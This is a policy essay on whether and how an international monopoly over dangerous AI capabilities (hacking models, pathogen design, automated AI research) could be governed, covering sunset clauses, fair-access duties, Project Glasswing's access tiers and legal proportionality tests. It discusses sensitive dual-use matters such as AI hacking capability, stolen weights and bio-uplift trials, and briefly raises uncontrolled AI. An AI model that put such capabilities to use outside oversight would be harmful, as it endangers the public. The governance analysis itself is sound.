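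North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since it took effect in 1970, which suggests that a right to leave needn't destroy an arrangement. However, most members had no material for a bomb, and many had allies who would have objected to their leaving. The treaty also had a form of expiry date, because its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and countries without nuclear weapons thereby gave up their best opportunity to press the others to disarm.

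With AI, one departure could be enough to end a monopoly. Suppose that each of the nine founders in MacAskill's draft held a working copy of the models, and that each had a 2% chance of leaving in any year, whatever the others did. The chance that at least one left within five years would be

1 − 0.98⁴⁵ ≈ 60%.

If departing members can take nothing with them, the monopoly survives, but members can't realistically leave. Britain kept its plutonium when it left Euratom, but the monopoly's remaining members couldn't safely let a departing member keep a model. No treaty can fully resolve this conflict, but one could let departing members keep finished products, such as repaired software and vaccines, and develop the capability themselves. For hacking, a member with its own chips could use that right. For pathogen design, the other members would probably refuse to grant it, because they would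 be releasing one country from a ban they thought everybody needed. How useful the right is depends on how long a newcomer takes to catch up.

### How far the others are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match the leading closed models' earlier scores. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using an index of many benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) does so using only cybersecurity tests.

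| Open-weight models compared | Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | General | 177 days |
| Best models since January 2026, on average | General | 4 months |
| China's GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The general delay hasn't changed much from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months. Even when the delay is short, the difference in ability can still be large. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined the cyber capabilities of an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

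These measurements can overstate or understate the delay between closed and open models. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score often does so partly by luck. Closed models usually get more attempts, so the delay may look longer than it is. But the comparisons leave out models that companies keep to themselves, so a monopolist that published nothing could be much further ahead than any figure in the table suggests.

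A monopoly would also change how long outsiders take to catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from its own researchers and chips, and the rest comes from America through smuggled chips, spying and, above all, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If the holder of the monopoly let nobody query its hacking model, outsiders couldn't distill it. If they then advanced at half their present speed, a delay of six and a half months would become thirteen.

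A monopoly on a fixed level of hacking ability would probably end by itself within a year or two, unless the holder could also stop foreign developers from training strong general models. But the holder might stay ahead for much longer, because its own abilities would improve too.

### A date or a catch-up test

The treaty's drafters could have the monopoly expire on a fixed date or when equivalent models appear elsewhere. A date is easy to check, but they have to choose it before they know how fast the field will move. Open models currently take about 6.5 months to catch up to a given level of hacking skill, so a five-year monopoly on one level would last about nine times that long (60 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 9). For most of those five years, it would restrict almost no one but law-abiding developers.

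A catch-up test would end the monopoly once, say, two developers outside it had models that passed the same test as the holder's original model. This adjusts to the speed of the field. It also has some awkward consequences:

- If the treaty forbids everyone else to build such a model, only a country outside it or a lawbreaker can trigger the sunset.
- The holder would have a reason to sabotage its rivals or dispute their results, so somebody else would have to run the tests.
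- A thief who published the weights would end the monopoly overnight, perhaps before anyone had prepared.

The holder of an AI monopoly could also use the spread of the capability as a reason to keep the monopoly, arguing that the world now needs a strong defender with special powers. Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus stocks made a similar argument when more people gained the means to make the virus. The treaty would therefore have to make the monopoly expire automatically and leave any renewal to members that don't run the project.

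For hacking, a catch-up test with a final deadline of two or three years seems most sensible. The code-breaking monopoly could expire once old encryption is replaced, with a time limit so that one slow bank couldn't prolong it indefinitely. Neither kind of expiry suits pathogen design, because the defences take so long to build. Members should expect that they might have to renew that mandate for decades.

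Automated AI research is the opposite case. If the holder's lead kept growing, no other developer would ever build an equivalent model, so only a fixed expiry date could end the monopoly. Other developers would then only gain permission to start, perhaps several years behind the holder.

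## What access a sole holder would owe to others

If a monopoly on pathogen design has to last for decades, everyone else will depend on its holder for just as long. Lawmakers have usually required businesses that people can't avoid, such as the only railway through a valley, to serve the public on fair terms. Applying the same duties to the holder of a hacking model is much harder, because serving the public could help an attacker.

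### Duties on businesses that people can't avoid

The oldest of these duties is common carriage, which requires a company such as a railway to serve everyone who asks and can pay, on equal terms. Public-utility regulation adds control over prices, without which a company that has to accept every customer could still exclude some by charging them too much. A regulator typically lets an electricity company recover its costs and earn a reasonable profit, and makes it publish its rates.

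Some laws also stop carriers from competing with their customers. Under the Hepburn Act of 1906, American railways couldn't carry goods, other than timber, from companies in which they had a stake. A railway with no coal mines of its own had no reason to delay another company's coal.

Legislators and regulators impose these duties in advance. Under the essential facilities doctrine, a court can impose one afterwards, through antitrust law. The doctrine goes back to 1912, when a group of railways controlled the crossings of the Mississippi at St Louis. The Supreme Court let the group survive if it admitted other railways or charged them nearly equal terms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* sets out the four things that a plaintiff must prove, as a federal appeals court defined them in a later case:

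- A monopolist controls the facility.
- A competitor can't practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
- The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

The U.S. Supreme Court has never adopted the essential facilities doctrine, and it left little room for it in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). A 1996 law required Verizon to share its local telephone network in New York with rivals. When many of the rivals' orders went unfilled, a law firm that bought its telephone service from one of them sued Verizon under antitrust law. The Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forced sharing can discourage both the monopolist and its rivals from investing, makes judges set prices and terms they don't understand, and may help competitors collude by bringing them together to negotiate. The Court added that the doctrine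 "serves no purpose" where a regulator can already compel access.

*Trinko* has its critics. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) objects that the Court showed monopolists too much deference and disparaged doctrines that lower courts had accepted. But the worry about judges is reasonable. One witness quoted by the U.S. Department of Justice recalled that General Motors and the Federal Trade Commission argued for 19 years about what terms were reasonable. (The department withdrew its report in 2009, a year after publishing it.)

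The essential facilities doctrine would do little for people who depended on an AI monopoly. A plaintiff could easily prove that the holder controlled the capability and that competitors couldn't duplicate it, since the law itself would stop them. The plaintiff would also have to show that the holder could feasibly provide the capability. The holder would answer that it couldn't do so safely, and few judges could tell whether that was true. A hospital that needed its software checked would have no claim because it isn't a competitor. And American antitrust law doesn't apply to the federal government, which might be the holder.

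The mandate would therefore have to create the duty and name a regulator to enforce it. This is consistent with *Trinko*, where regulators had already made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to its rivals before the case reached the Supreme Court.

### Proposals to treat AI as a utility

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman propose utility-style rules for the AI industry. A few companies dominate the supply of chips and cloud computing, and they can favour their own products or copy those of customers who depend on them. The professors would consider separating cloud computing from the businesses that use it, much as the Hepburn Act separated railways from mines. They would also consider requiring chip designers, cloud companies and developers of general-purpose models to serve all customers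 equally at published prices.

A common objection is that AI changes too fast to regulate this way. Proponents reply that the models change quickly but the structure of the industry doesn't, and that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. They concede that equal treatment is hard to enforce. A regulator has to watch how a company behaves or wait for complaints, and customers may be afraid to complain about a supplier they can't replace. Separation is easier to check because the regulator only has to establish whether a company owns a forbidden business.

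Separation would suit a monopoly on AI hacking capabilities. A holder that also sold security software could give its own product the best model and its competitors a slower one. If the mandate kept the holder out of that market, it would have no motive to favor itself. A public option, another of the professors' tools, wouldn't fit because it is a public service that competes with private ones, and a monopoly rules out a second supplier.

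The investment objection in *Trinko* is weaker here, and half of it supports access. The Court feared that rivals who could share Verizon's network wouldn't build their own, which would be a loss in telephone service. But a monopoly on pathogen design is meant to keep anyone else from building the capability, and good access to its benefits makes rivals less inclined to try.

### Why the holder can't serve everyone

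A common carrier for hacking would have to serve hackers. Even a holder that vetted its customers would add risk with each one. Suppose that one approved customer in 10,000 misuses the model or lets a criminal into its account. With 200 customers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

With 200,000 customers, the holder should expect about 20 such cases. That many customers is realistic, since Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

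A duty to serve can apply even when the goods are dangerous. In 2009 American regulators told the Union Pacific railway that it had to keep offering to carry chlorine, which can kill people if a tank car leaks. The railway had to work within safety rules set by others. The comparison with a hacking model is imperfect, because some people who want the model plan to attack with it, while nearly everyone who ships chlorine wants it to arrive safely.

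The damage a malicious customer can do depends on the capability. A hacking model runs on the holder's computers, so the holder can watch for misuse and close the account, though perhaps only after the customer has attacked a hospital. A customer who used a model to design a pathogen might already have the design by the time the holder closed the account, and customers with unrestricted use of automated AI researchers might soon no longer need the holder.

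### Who received Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared its restricted hacking model in 2026, is the nearest thing to a trial of such access. For a short time, the people Anthropic turned away had few alternatives, though Anthropic didn't have a monopoly, as OpenAI soon had a comparable model.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven organisations joined the company at the launch on 7 April: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access to Claude Mythos Preview. They were all to use it for defence, mainly to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. After using up their free credits,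 they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

| Date (2026) | Who gained access | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Defensive work |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Anthropic's security requirements |
| August | Defenders using the products of Anthropic's security partners | Access through the partner's product |
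| 6 October | Organisations and individuals that pass vetting | One of three levels of access |

The June group included power, water and health companies. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The August expansion, described in ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), came with $35 million in credits for open-source developers. But ten days after the June expansion, the US government's directive cut off every foreign user, regardless of what Anthropic had promised them.

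### Complaints about the choice

Leicht's *Cut Off* describes security start-ups, consultancies and allied governments reading the April announcement and finding only a short list of American corporations. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations then spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The excluded companies had a commercial grievance as well as a security one, because CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could use the tool from the first day while their smaller competitors had to do without it.

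Anthropic chose the June partners mostly by how much harm an attack on their software could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use a scarce model, and better than choosing the highest bidder. But an attack could disable every hospital computer in a country of five million and still affect far fewer people than that. The country's government might reasonably think its own cybersecurity agency deserved access before another American bank.

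Other critics say a private company has no standing to make such choices, however carefully it makes them. Suppose two rival governments claim the same country, and each asks for help protecting the electricity grid. Helping only one would mean taking its side, and helping neither might favour whichever is better at hacking. A company that tried to support only democracies would have to decide when an ally had stopped being a democracy. Voters can't remove the company's managers for bad decisions, and the people most affected may live in countries where it has no office.

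These critics are right about a lasting arrangement, but in April 2026 no public body was ready to choose, and delay would have left the partners' software exposed for longer. The US government also used unpublished criteria that summer, which shows that public officials can choose as opaquely as a company. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body of public and private organisations might be best placed to do such work in the medium term. That body would have a better claim to decide, as long as the countries that depended on it had a say in its rules.

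### Supplying results instead of the model

A holder could work like an AI fuel bank, giving others the model's results but not the model. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic did this for open-source software by running Mythos Preview itself on more than 1,000 projects. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them.

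Anthropic reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers without giving them the model, and it had counted repairs for only 75 of them (14%). Many of the reports were recent, and the count probably missed some repairs, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. A duty to supply results would also need to come with money for repairs, or it would mostly produce a long list of unrepaired flaws.

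Since October, Anthropic has also offered open-source projects regular free scans and has started a programme to send engineers to the operators of power grids and water systems (Anthropic, 2026). Security firms can sell a similar service. The firm's staff use the model, and the customer sees only the finished report, not the model's raw output, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* calls a managed service.

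Results-only access gives the holder the advantage of learning about its customers' weaknesses before they do. Even customers who use the model directly must generally let Anthropic keep their data to look for misuse. This is a reasonable safety measure, but a state-run monopoly could pass the same data to its spies. A ban on attacks and spying by the holder would have to cover this data too.

### Defence first, with published criteria

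Some defenders need the model itself. A bank may not want to send its code to a stranger, and a professional tester has to try many attacks and adjust each one. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) addresses this by sorting applicants into three levels based on their work.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
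| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on one's own systems, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

This puts defensive uses first, with the quickest decisions and the lightest checks. The criteria are public and fairly concrete. For example, a small testing firm without the usual accreditation can qualify for the middle level if it has been registered for a year, has two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can show a recent report or client reference. In April, a start-up in that position had no published criteria to consult, only a list of companies that did not include it.

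The programme is weaker on appeals. A rejected applicant may apply again after seven days, but the published rules mention no outside body that could overrule Anthropic. The company may also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It reviews every application for the top level together with the US government, so a European company that tests power grids needs approval from US officials, whom Europeans can't vote for or easily sue.

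A company with competitors can perhaps defend such terms, since a customer it rejects can try OpenAI. A sole holder would owe more: written reasons, a deadline, and an appeal to somebody who neither runs the monopoly nor profits from it, as Euratom's users have. The holder could keep supplying results during the appeal, so a hospital disputing whether its staff should use the model would still get its repairs.

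### Price and scarcity

At Anthropic's April prices, a job in which the model reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million would cost

(20 × $25) + (2 × $125) = $750.

A bank could easily pay the sole holder to check its systems, but regular checks of many systems would become expensive for a village water company. A regulator could cap the price at the holder's costs plus a reasonable profit, and governments could pay for customers who still couldn't afford the checks.

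A price cap alone wouldn't guarantee access, because each additional customer uses computing power that the holder may not have. Leicht contrasts this with ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy. If a low price attracted more work than the chips could handle, the holder would have to choose whom to serve first, and could favour its friends without refusing anyone. The mandate would therefore need a rule for shortages. Dividing capacity in proportion to orders, as Euratom does with supplies, is simple but rewards customers who order more than they need. Giving priority to the systems whose failure would do the most harm seems better, provided someone other than the holder ranks them.

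Leicht's own remedy is for allied countries to offer American data centres cheap electricity in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. If a company broke its promise, the country could cut the power and leave the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't run. This would work for a country with energy to spare, but most of the countries likely to need help have less to offer.

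### American enrichment sales

The US government has already run a near-monopoly on a dangerous capability under many of these duties. Until the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) enriched almost all the uranium for power reactors outside the communist countries, in three plants built for the weapons programme. A 1964 law let customers pay the AEC to enrich their own uranium, starting in 1969. The AEC had to put its terms in writing, treat domestic customers equally, and charge foreign ones at least as much. Foreign customers also needed a government agreement promising peaceful use. They received reactor fuel, but the AEC kept the enrichment technology secret.

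The arrangement broke down when the AEC ran out of capacity to sell. As reactor orders soared, the AEC began in 1973 to demand firm commitments about eight years before the first delivery. In mid-1974, with all its planned output sold, it stopped signing new contracts and left some foreign customers with only conditional ones. The Nixon and Ford administrations wanted private companies to build the next plants, which delayed any expansion by the government.

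The rival plants would probably have been built even without the closure. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, in the venture now called Urenco, and France and its partners founded another, Eurodif, in 1973. They wanted to depend less on Washington and to share in a growing business. The events of 1974 did bring them customers who might otherwise have stayed with the Americans, and by the mid-1980s the US had only about half the market.

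Brazil is a better example of a country that the closure pushed to seek its own enrichment technology. The AEC had made the contracts for Brazil's planned reactors conditional, and in 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. But the military government also had other motives, since it had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and wanted its own nuclear industry. The German process never worked commercially, but the Brazilian navy secretly developed centrifuges that did.

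Each new plant was also another place from which the technology could leak. In 1975 A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch firm working for Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and they helped the country build a bomb. The AEC's closure didn't cause the theft, since Urenco already existed, but the theft shows that dangerous technology can leak when a monopoly's customers decide to become producers.

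### When customers decide to build their own

A dependent country can compare what it saves by buying with what it would lose in a cut-off. Suppose that buying saves it $100 million a year compared with running its own plant, and that a cut-off would cost it $2 billion. Building makes sense once the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds

$100 million ÷ $2 billion = 5%.

If the monopolist raises its prices until the saving is only $20 million, a 1% chance is enough. Fair prices and reliable supply therefore both protect a monopoly by making duplication unattractive. The AEC's equal terms were of little use to a customer it had no capacity to serve, so a duty to supply has to include a duty to build enough capacity, or at least to warn customers of a shortage years ahead.

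Fair access removes only a country's defensive reason to build the capability. It won't satisfy a country that wants the capability for its own power or prestige, as France and Brazil did. Defense may be most countries' main reason for software flaws and vaccines, but probably not for AI research.

An AI monopolist would also have less time than the AEC to repair a loss of trust. Eurodif started production about six years after its founding. Open-weight models are only six or seven months behind in hacking, so customers whom the holder treated badly might have another supplier within months, and that supplier might not vet anyone.

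## Testing a monopoly for necessity and proportionality

Fair access makes a monopoly more acceptable, but it doesn't show that the monopoly is necessary. Judges have often considered this question, because governments often claim that public safety requires restricting a business. European courts have applied a general proportionality test to state monopolies on gambling and alcohol. American courts have no single equivalent, and how much justification they require depends largely on whether the restricted activity counts as speech.

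Neither body of law would bind an international AI project directly. But a country that joined one would have to pass laws at home, and those laws could be challenged in these courts.

### The European test

A full proportionality test has four steps:

1. The restriction must have a legitimate aim, such as public health.
2. It must be suitable, which means that it really helps to achieve the aim.
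3. It must be necessary. If a milder measure would work equally well, the restriction fails.
4. The benefits must outweigh the harm the restriction does.

The European Court of Justice's usual formula comes from its 1995 *Gebhard* judgment, as *Gambling and Its Regulation in the Context of EU Law* explains. The formula covers the first three steps and adds that the measure must not discriminate. In gambling cases, the Court mostly leaves the fourth step to governments, which may decide how much protection they want.

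In *Markus Stoß* (2010), the European Court of Justice considered betting shops in two German states that took sports bets for bookmakers licensed in Austria, Britain, Malta and Gibraltar. Officials told the shops to stop or pay €10,000, because only the states could organise such bets. The Court accepted that a government may choose a monopoly instead of licensing private firms, since it can influence a monopolist it controls in ways that go beyond ordinary regulation. The government doesn't need to have completed a study before the law was passed, but it must give the court reviewing the law evidence that the restriction is proportionate.

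However, the Court held that only a particularly high level of protection can justify a monopoly, and that the holder must pursue that protection consistently, under strict public control. According to the German judges, the monopolist advertised its lotteries heavily, private firms could run slot machines, which are more addictive than sports bets, and officials had recently relaxed the limits on those machines. The Court said that a national judge could conclude from this that the monopoly no longer served its purpose. Revenue for good causes could be a welcome side effect but not the justification. German courts ruled against the sports-betting monopoly both before and after this judgment, according to a later opinion at the European Court of Justice.

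A monopoly can pass the consistency test without shrinking the holder's business. In *Ladbrokes v Sporttotalisator* (2010), the European Court of Justice allowed an exclusive licensee to advertise and add new games, if the policy as a whole actually reduced addiction and fraud. The argument is that attractive legal games draw players away from illegal ones.

A government may also decide later to lift a restriction. Germany banned online slot machines, then began to license them in July 2021. A player who had lost money during the ban sued to get it back. The European Court of Justice's *Online games of chance* (2026) reports that the switch to licences didn't by itself make the earlier ban inconsistent. A government could therefore end an AI monopoly without conceding that it had been unlawful from the start, so it would have one less excuse for keeping it.

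### Monopolies that leak or overreach

Finland is giving up part of its gambling monopoly because people gambled outside it. In 2021, the competition authority estimated that they spent €520–590 million this way, according to DLA Piper (2025). Under the reform, private companies can get licences for betting and online casino games from 2027, while the state company keeps lotteries and physical slot machines under exclusive ten-year licences. The reform aims to draw players into a market that officials can supervise. But *General information on the gambling system reform*, from the Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, says experts think the proposal may increase harm because it allows advertising for some of the riskiest games.

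Failing to keep outsiders out matters much more in biology than in gambling. A betting monopoly that keeps 80% of players has achieved most of its purpose, but one outsider with a pathogen model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In *Stoß*, the Court held that difficulty enforcing a monopoly online doesn't make it unlawful. That is reasonable for gambling but too lenient for an AI monopoly, which is only useful if it keeps nearly everyone else from getting the model.

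A court can accept a monopoly and still reject the rules around it. In *Criminal proceedings against Harry Franzén* (1997), the European Court of Justice let Sweden's state chain Systembolaget remain the only alcohol retailer because it didn't discriminate against imports, but rejected the licence that Sweden demanded from importers.

A later case began when several Swedes ordered Spanish wine by post and customs officers confiscated it. Sweden said its ban on private imports limited drinking and protected the young. In *Klas Rosengren and Others v. Riksåklagaren* (2007), the European Court of Justice found the ban unsuitable for limiting drinking, because Systembolaget would import the same wine for a 17% margin and had apparently never limited drinking by refusing an order. The ban mostly protected Systembolaget's trade. It was also unnecessary for protecting the young, because it applied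 to adults of every age, and buyers could instead have signed a declaration that they were over 20.

MacAskill's draft treaty gives only members a right to buy frontier chips, a rule that would need the same scrutiny. Even if the monopoly on dangerous training runs were justified, this rule would need a separate reason, and protecting the members' lead wouldn't be a good one.

Exceptions can weaken a monopoly too. Since June 2025, Sweden has let small producers sell alcohol at the farm, in a six-year trial described by NordAN, a network of temperance groups. The Swedish Government argues that tight limits on these sales keep the arrangement proportionate. In *Alcoholic Goods and Sweden*, the legal scholar Graham Butler had already concluded that the monopoly's compatibility with EU law was questionable. An AI monopoly that exempted its members' armies or favourite companies would raise similar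 doubts.

### What American courts would demand

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how US courts might treat licences for AI models and secrecy for AI research. Mark and Scher favour such controls (Scher worked on MIRI's draft treaty), so their warnings about the legal obstacles deserve some weight. Their analysis suggests four levels of scrutiny.

| Type of rule | What the government must show | Possible AI example |
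|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economic regulation | A rational link to a legitimate interest | Sole right to sell a hacking service |
| Limit on speech, whatever its content | A substantial link to an important interest | Limits on what software can do |
| Limit on speech because of its content (strict scrutiny) | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest | A required test that a model withholds bioweapon instructions |
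| Ban on publication in advance (classic prior restraint) | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | Classified AI research |

Under the lowest level of judicial scrutiny, Congress could probably create a monopoly without proving that licences would fail. Under strict scrutiny, a restriction on speech generally has to be the least restrictive way to achieve the government's goal. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that led cable companies to show sexually explicit channels only late at night, because the government hadn't shown that the less restrictive option of blocking the channels for households that asked would fail.

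It is unsettled which level applies to AI. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably covers training algorithms, since engineers write them and discuss them with each other. They think it probably doesn't cover weights, which are instructions to a machine. If so, a monopoly on holding certain weights would be much easier to defend than a monopoly on knowing how to produce them.

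A licensing system that affects speech also needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to court review, and the government must justify each refusal. The letter that took Fable 5 off the market gave no details of the security concern. A licensing office that refused licenses without giving such details would be vulnerable in court.

Secrecy for research would face the hardest test. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right. Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative danger, even an existential one, would be enough to justify such a ban.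 MIRI's draft treaty would ban the publication of some AI research, and an American court could strike down that part even after the US signed, because a treaty can't override the First Amendment. The security clearances that the NSA is reportedly considering for cryptographers might raise the same problem if they became compulsory.

Courts have been more willing to accept predictions of harm when judging narrower restrictions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from training two designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the US. Mark and Scher think a court could reason the same way about AI that helps people make biological weapons, but might find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract.

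Congress would also have to grant the power clearly, since courts no longer let agencies infer authority over major economic questions from vague laws. And an agency following the normal procedure could be too slow. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment 60 and review of the final rule another 90. That makes

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days,

or about eight months, before counting the time to write the rule. Open-weight models currently match the leaders' hacking skills in six or seven. Congress could shorten the procedure, although the public comments it would cut are also a chance for someone to suggest a milder rule.

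### Pathogen design

Preventing an engineered plague is clearly a legitimate aim. It is less certain that the monopoly would be a suitable means, because MacAskill exempts small training runs and specialist biology models can be small. A monopoly that covered large general models but ignored small pathogen models would be inconsistent, like a sports-betting monopoly in a country full of slot machines. To be consistent, the mandate would need a lower threshold for biology models or a rule based on the training data.

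To show that a monopoly is necessary, a government must first show that AI adds to the danger. The best public experiment on this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

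| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the people with AI got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

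So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder for both groups.

The trial can't show what later models do, because most participants' work came before GPT-5 was released in August 2025. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the laboratory behind the trial, calls it a snapshot of that summer. The trial also doesn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, or a novice who has automated laboratory equipment. The essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that novices are probably the wrong group to study if the worry is human extinction.

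The effect looks larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tests better than experts. But the newsletter *Novice Uplift?* points out that the novices' accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so they still got most answers wrong. Answering correctly also doesn't show that a novice could do the lab work, such as keeping cells alive for a month.

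This evidence would have made it hard to justify a monopoly on mid-2025 models as protection against novices. Assessing late-2026 models would require repeating the trial with more participants, including trained biologists. A government could still act before those results are available, as *Stoß* and *Holder* both allow, but the monopoly should then expire unless later trials support it.

It must also show that milder measures aren't enough:

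- Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. This fails if a supplier doesn't screen or an attacker owns a synthesis machine.
- Developers can remove hazardous biology from the training data, though researchers have tested this only on small models.
- Developers can block hazardous requests and give vetted scientists access, which doesn't stop a thief who copies the weights.
- Several licensed holders can meet one security standard, at the price of more copies to guard.
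- Governments can install air filters and stockpile vaccines and masks, which takes years.

The fair comparison is with these measures in combination, because an attacker may have to get past several of them. If each of three independent measures stopped 60% of attempts, only

0.4³ = 6.4%

would get through. (The figures are invented, and a skilled attacker who beats one safeguard is more likely to beat the next.) A monopoly would be necessary only if it stopped a meaningful part of that remainder. The best candidates are probably attacks by skilled groups using stolen weights, since none of the three AI-related measures reliably prevents theft.

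### Automated AI research

The aim of a monopoly on AI research needs closer examination because governments could have two different aims. Preventing AI that nobody can control is a legitimate aim. Staying ahead of foreign competitors is closer to raising revenue, which the European Court of Justice would accept only as a side benefit. A government that calls its lead a matter of national security will sometimes be right, but it should have to show what danger the lead prevents.

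If the danger is uncontrolled AI, a monopolist that builds superintelligence is doing what its mandate is meant to prevent. It could borrow the betting companies' argument and say that a supervised project draws research away from reckless ones. That argument works only if the reckless projects stop and the supervisors can slow the monopolist's project when its safety work falls behind. A monopolist that expanded as fast as it could to earn money for its shareholders would be much like the German lotteries.

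At the necessity step, the government would have to explain why it couldn't license several developers, inspect their largest runs and require approval before each big increase in capability. Licensing them this way would preserve some outside expertise and could slow everyone at once. A monopoly has an advantage if the developers can't trust each other to obey the limits, or if inspectors can't detect violations. But the monopoly depends on a ban on other developers doing the same work, and inspectors who can't tell whether five companies are automating AI research would also struggle to enforce that ban. A complete halt might work better than either option, but it is harsher, so the monopoly doesn't fail this step because a halt is possible.

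Under American law, the monopoly would be easiest to defend where it restricted computing. The government could probably justify a limit on who may run enormous training clusters, because that limit concerns machines and electricity. But much of AI research consists of ideas, and a ban on sharing them would be a classic prior restraint. Limits on computing are also easier to enforce because inspectors can count the machines.

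### Weighing one holder against five

A monopoly can pass the first three steps and still do more harm than good. An invented example shows what the fourth step involves. Suppose that five bodies hold a dangerous capability, and each has a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster through theft, error or misuse. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

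With one holder the risk is 2%, so the monopoly lowers it by 7.6 percentage points. Now suppose that strict licences cut each holder's risk to 0.5%, and that a sole holder would meet the same standard. Five holders then have a joint risk of 2.5%, and moving to one lowers it by only 2.0 points. If the sole holder became careless without competitors and its risk stayed at 2%, the reduction would be about half a point.

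The result also depends on the assumption of independence and on how the number of holders affects each one's risk.

| Assumption | Risk with five holders | Risk with one | Gain from monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks of 2% each | 9.6% | 2.0% | 7.6 points |
| Licences cut each risk to 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 2.0 points |
| Half of each 2% risk comes from a flaw they all share | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.9 points |
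| The sole holder attracts more thieves, tripling its risk | 9.6% | 6.0% | 3.6 points |
| Racing raises each of the five risks to 3% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 12.1 points |

A monopoly has no advantage over five holders if all five would fail at the same time for exactly the same reason, which could happen if they used the same defective safety method. Racing between holders increases the advantage of a monopoly and is the strongest reason to prefer one holder.

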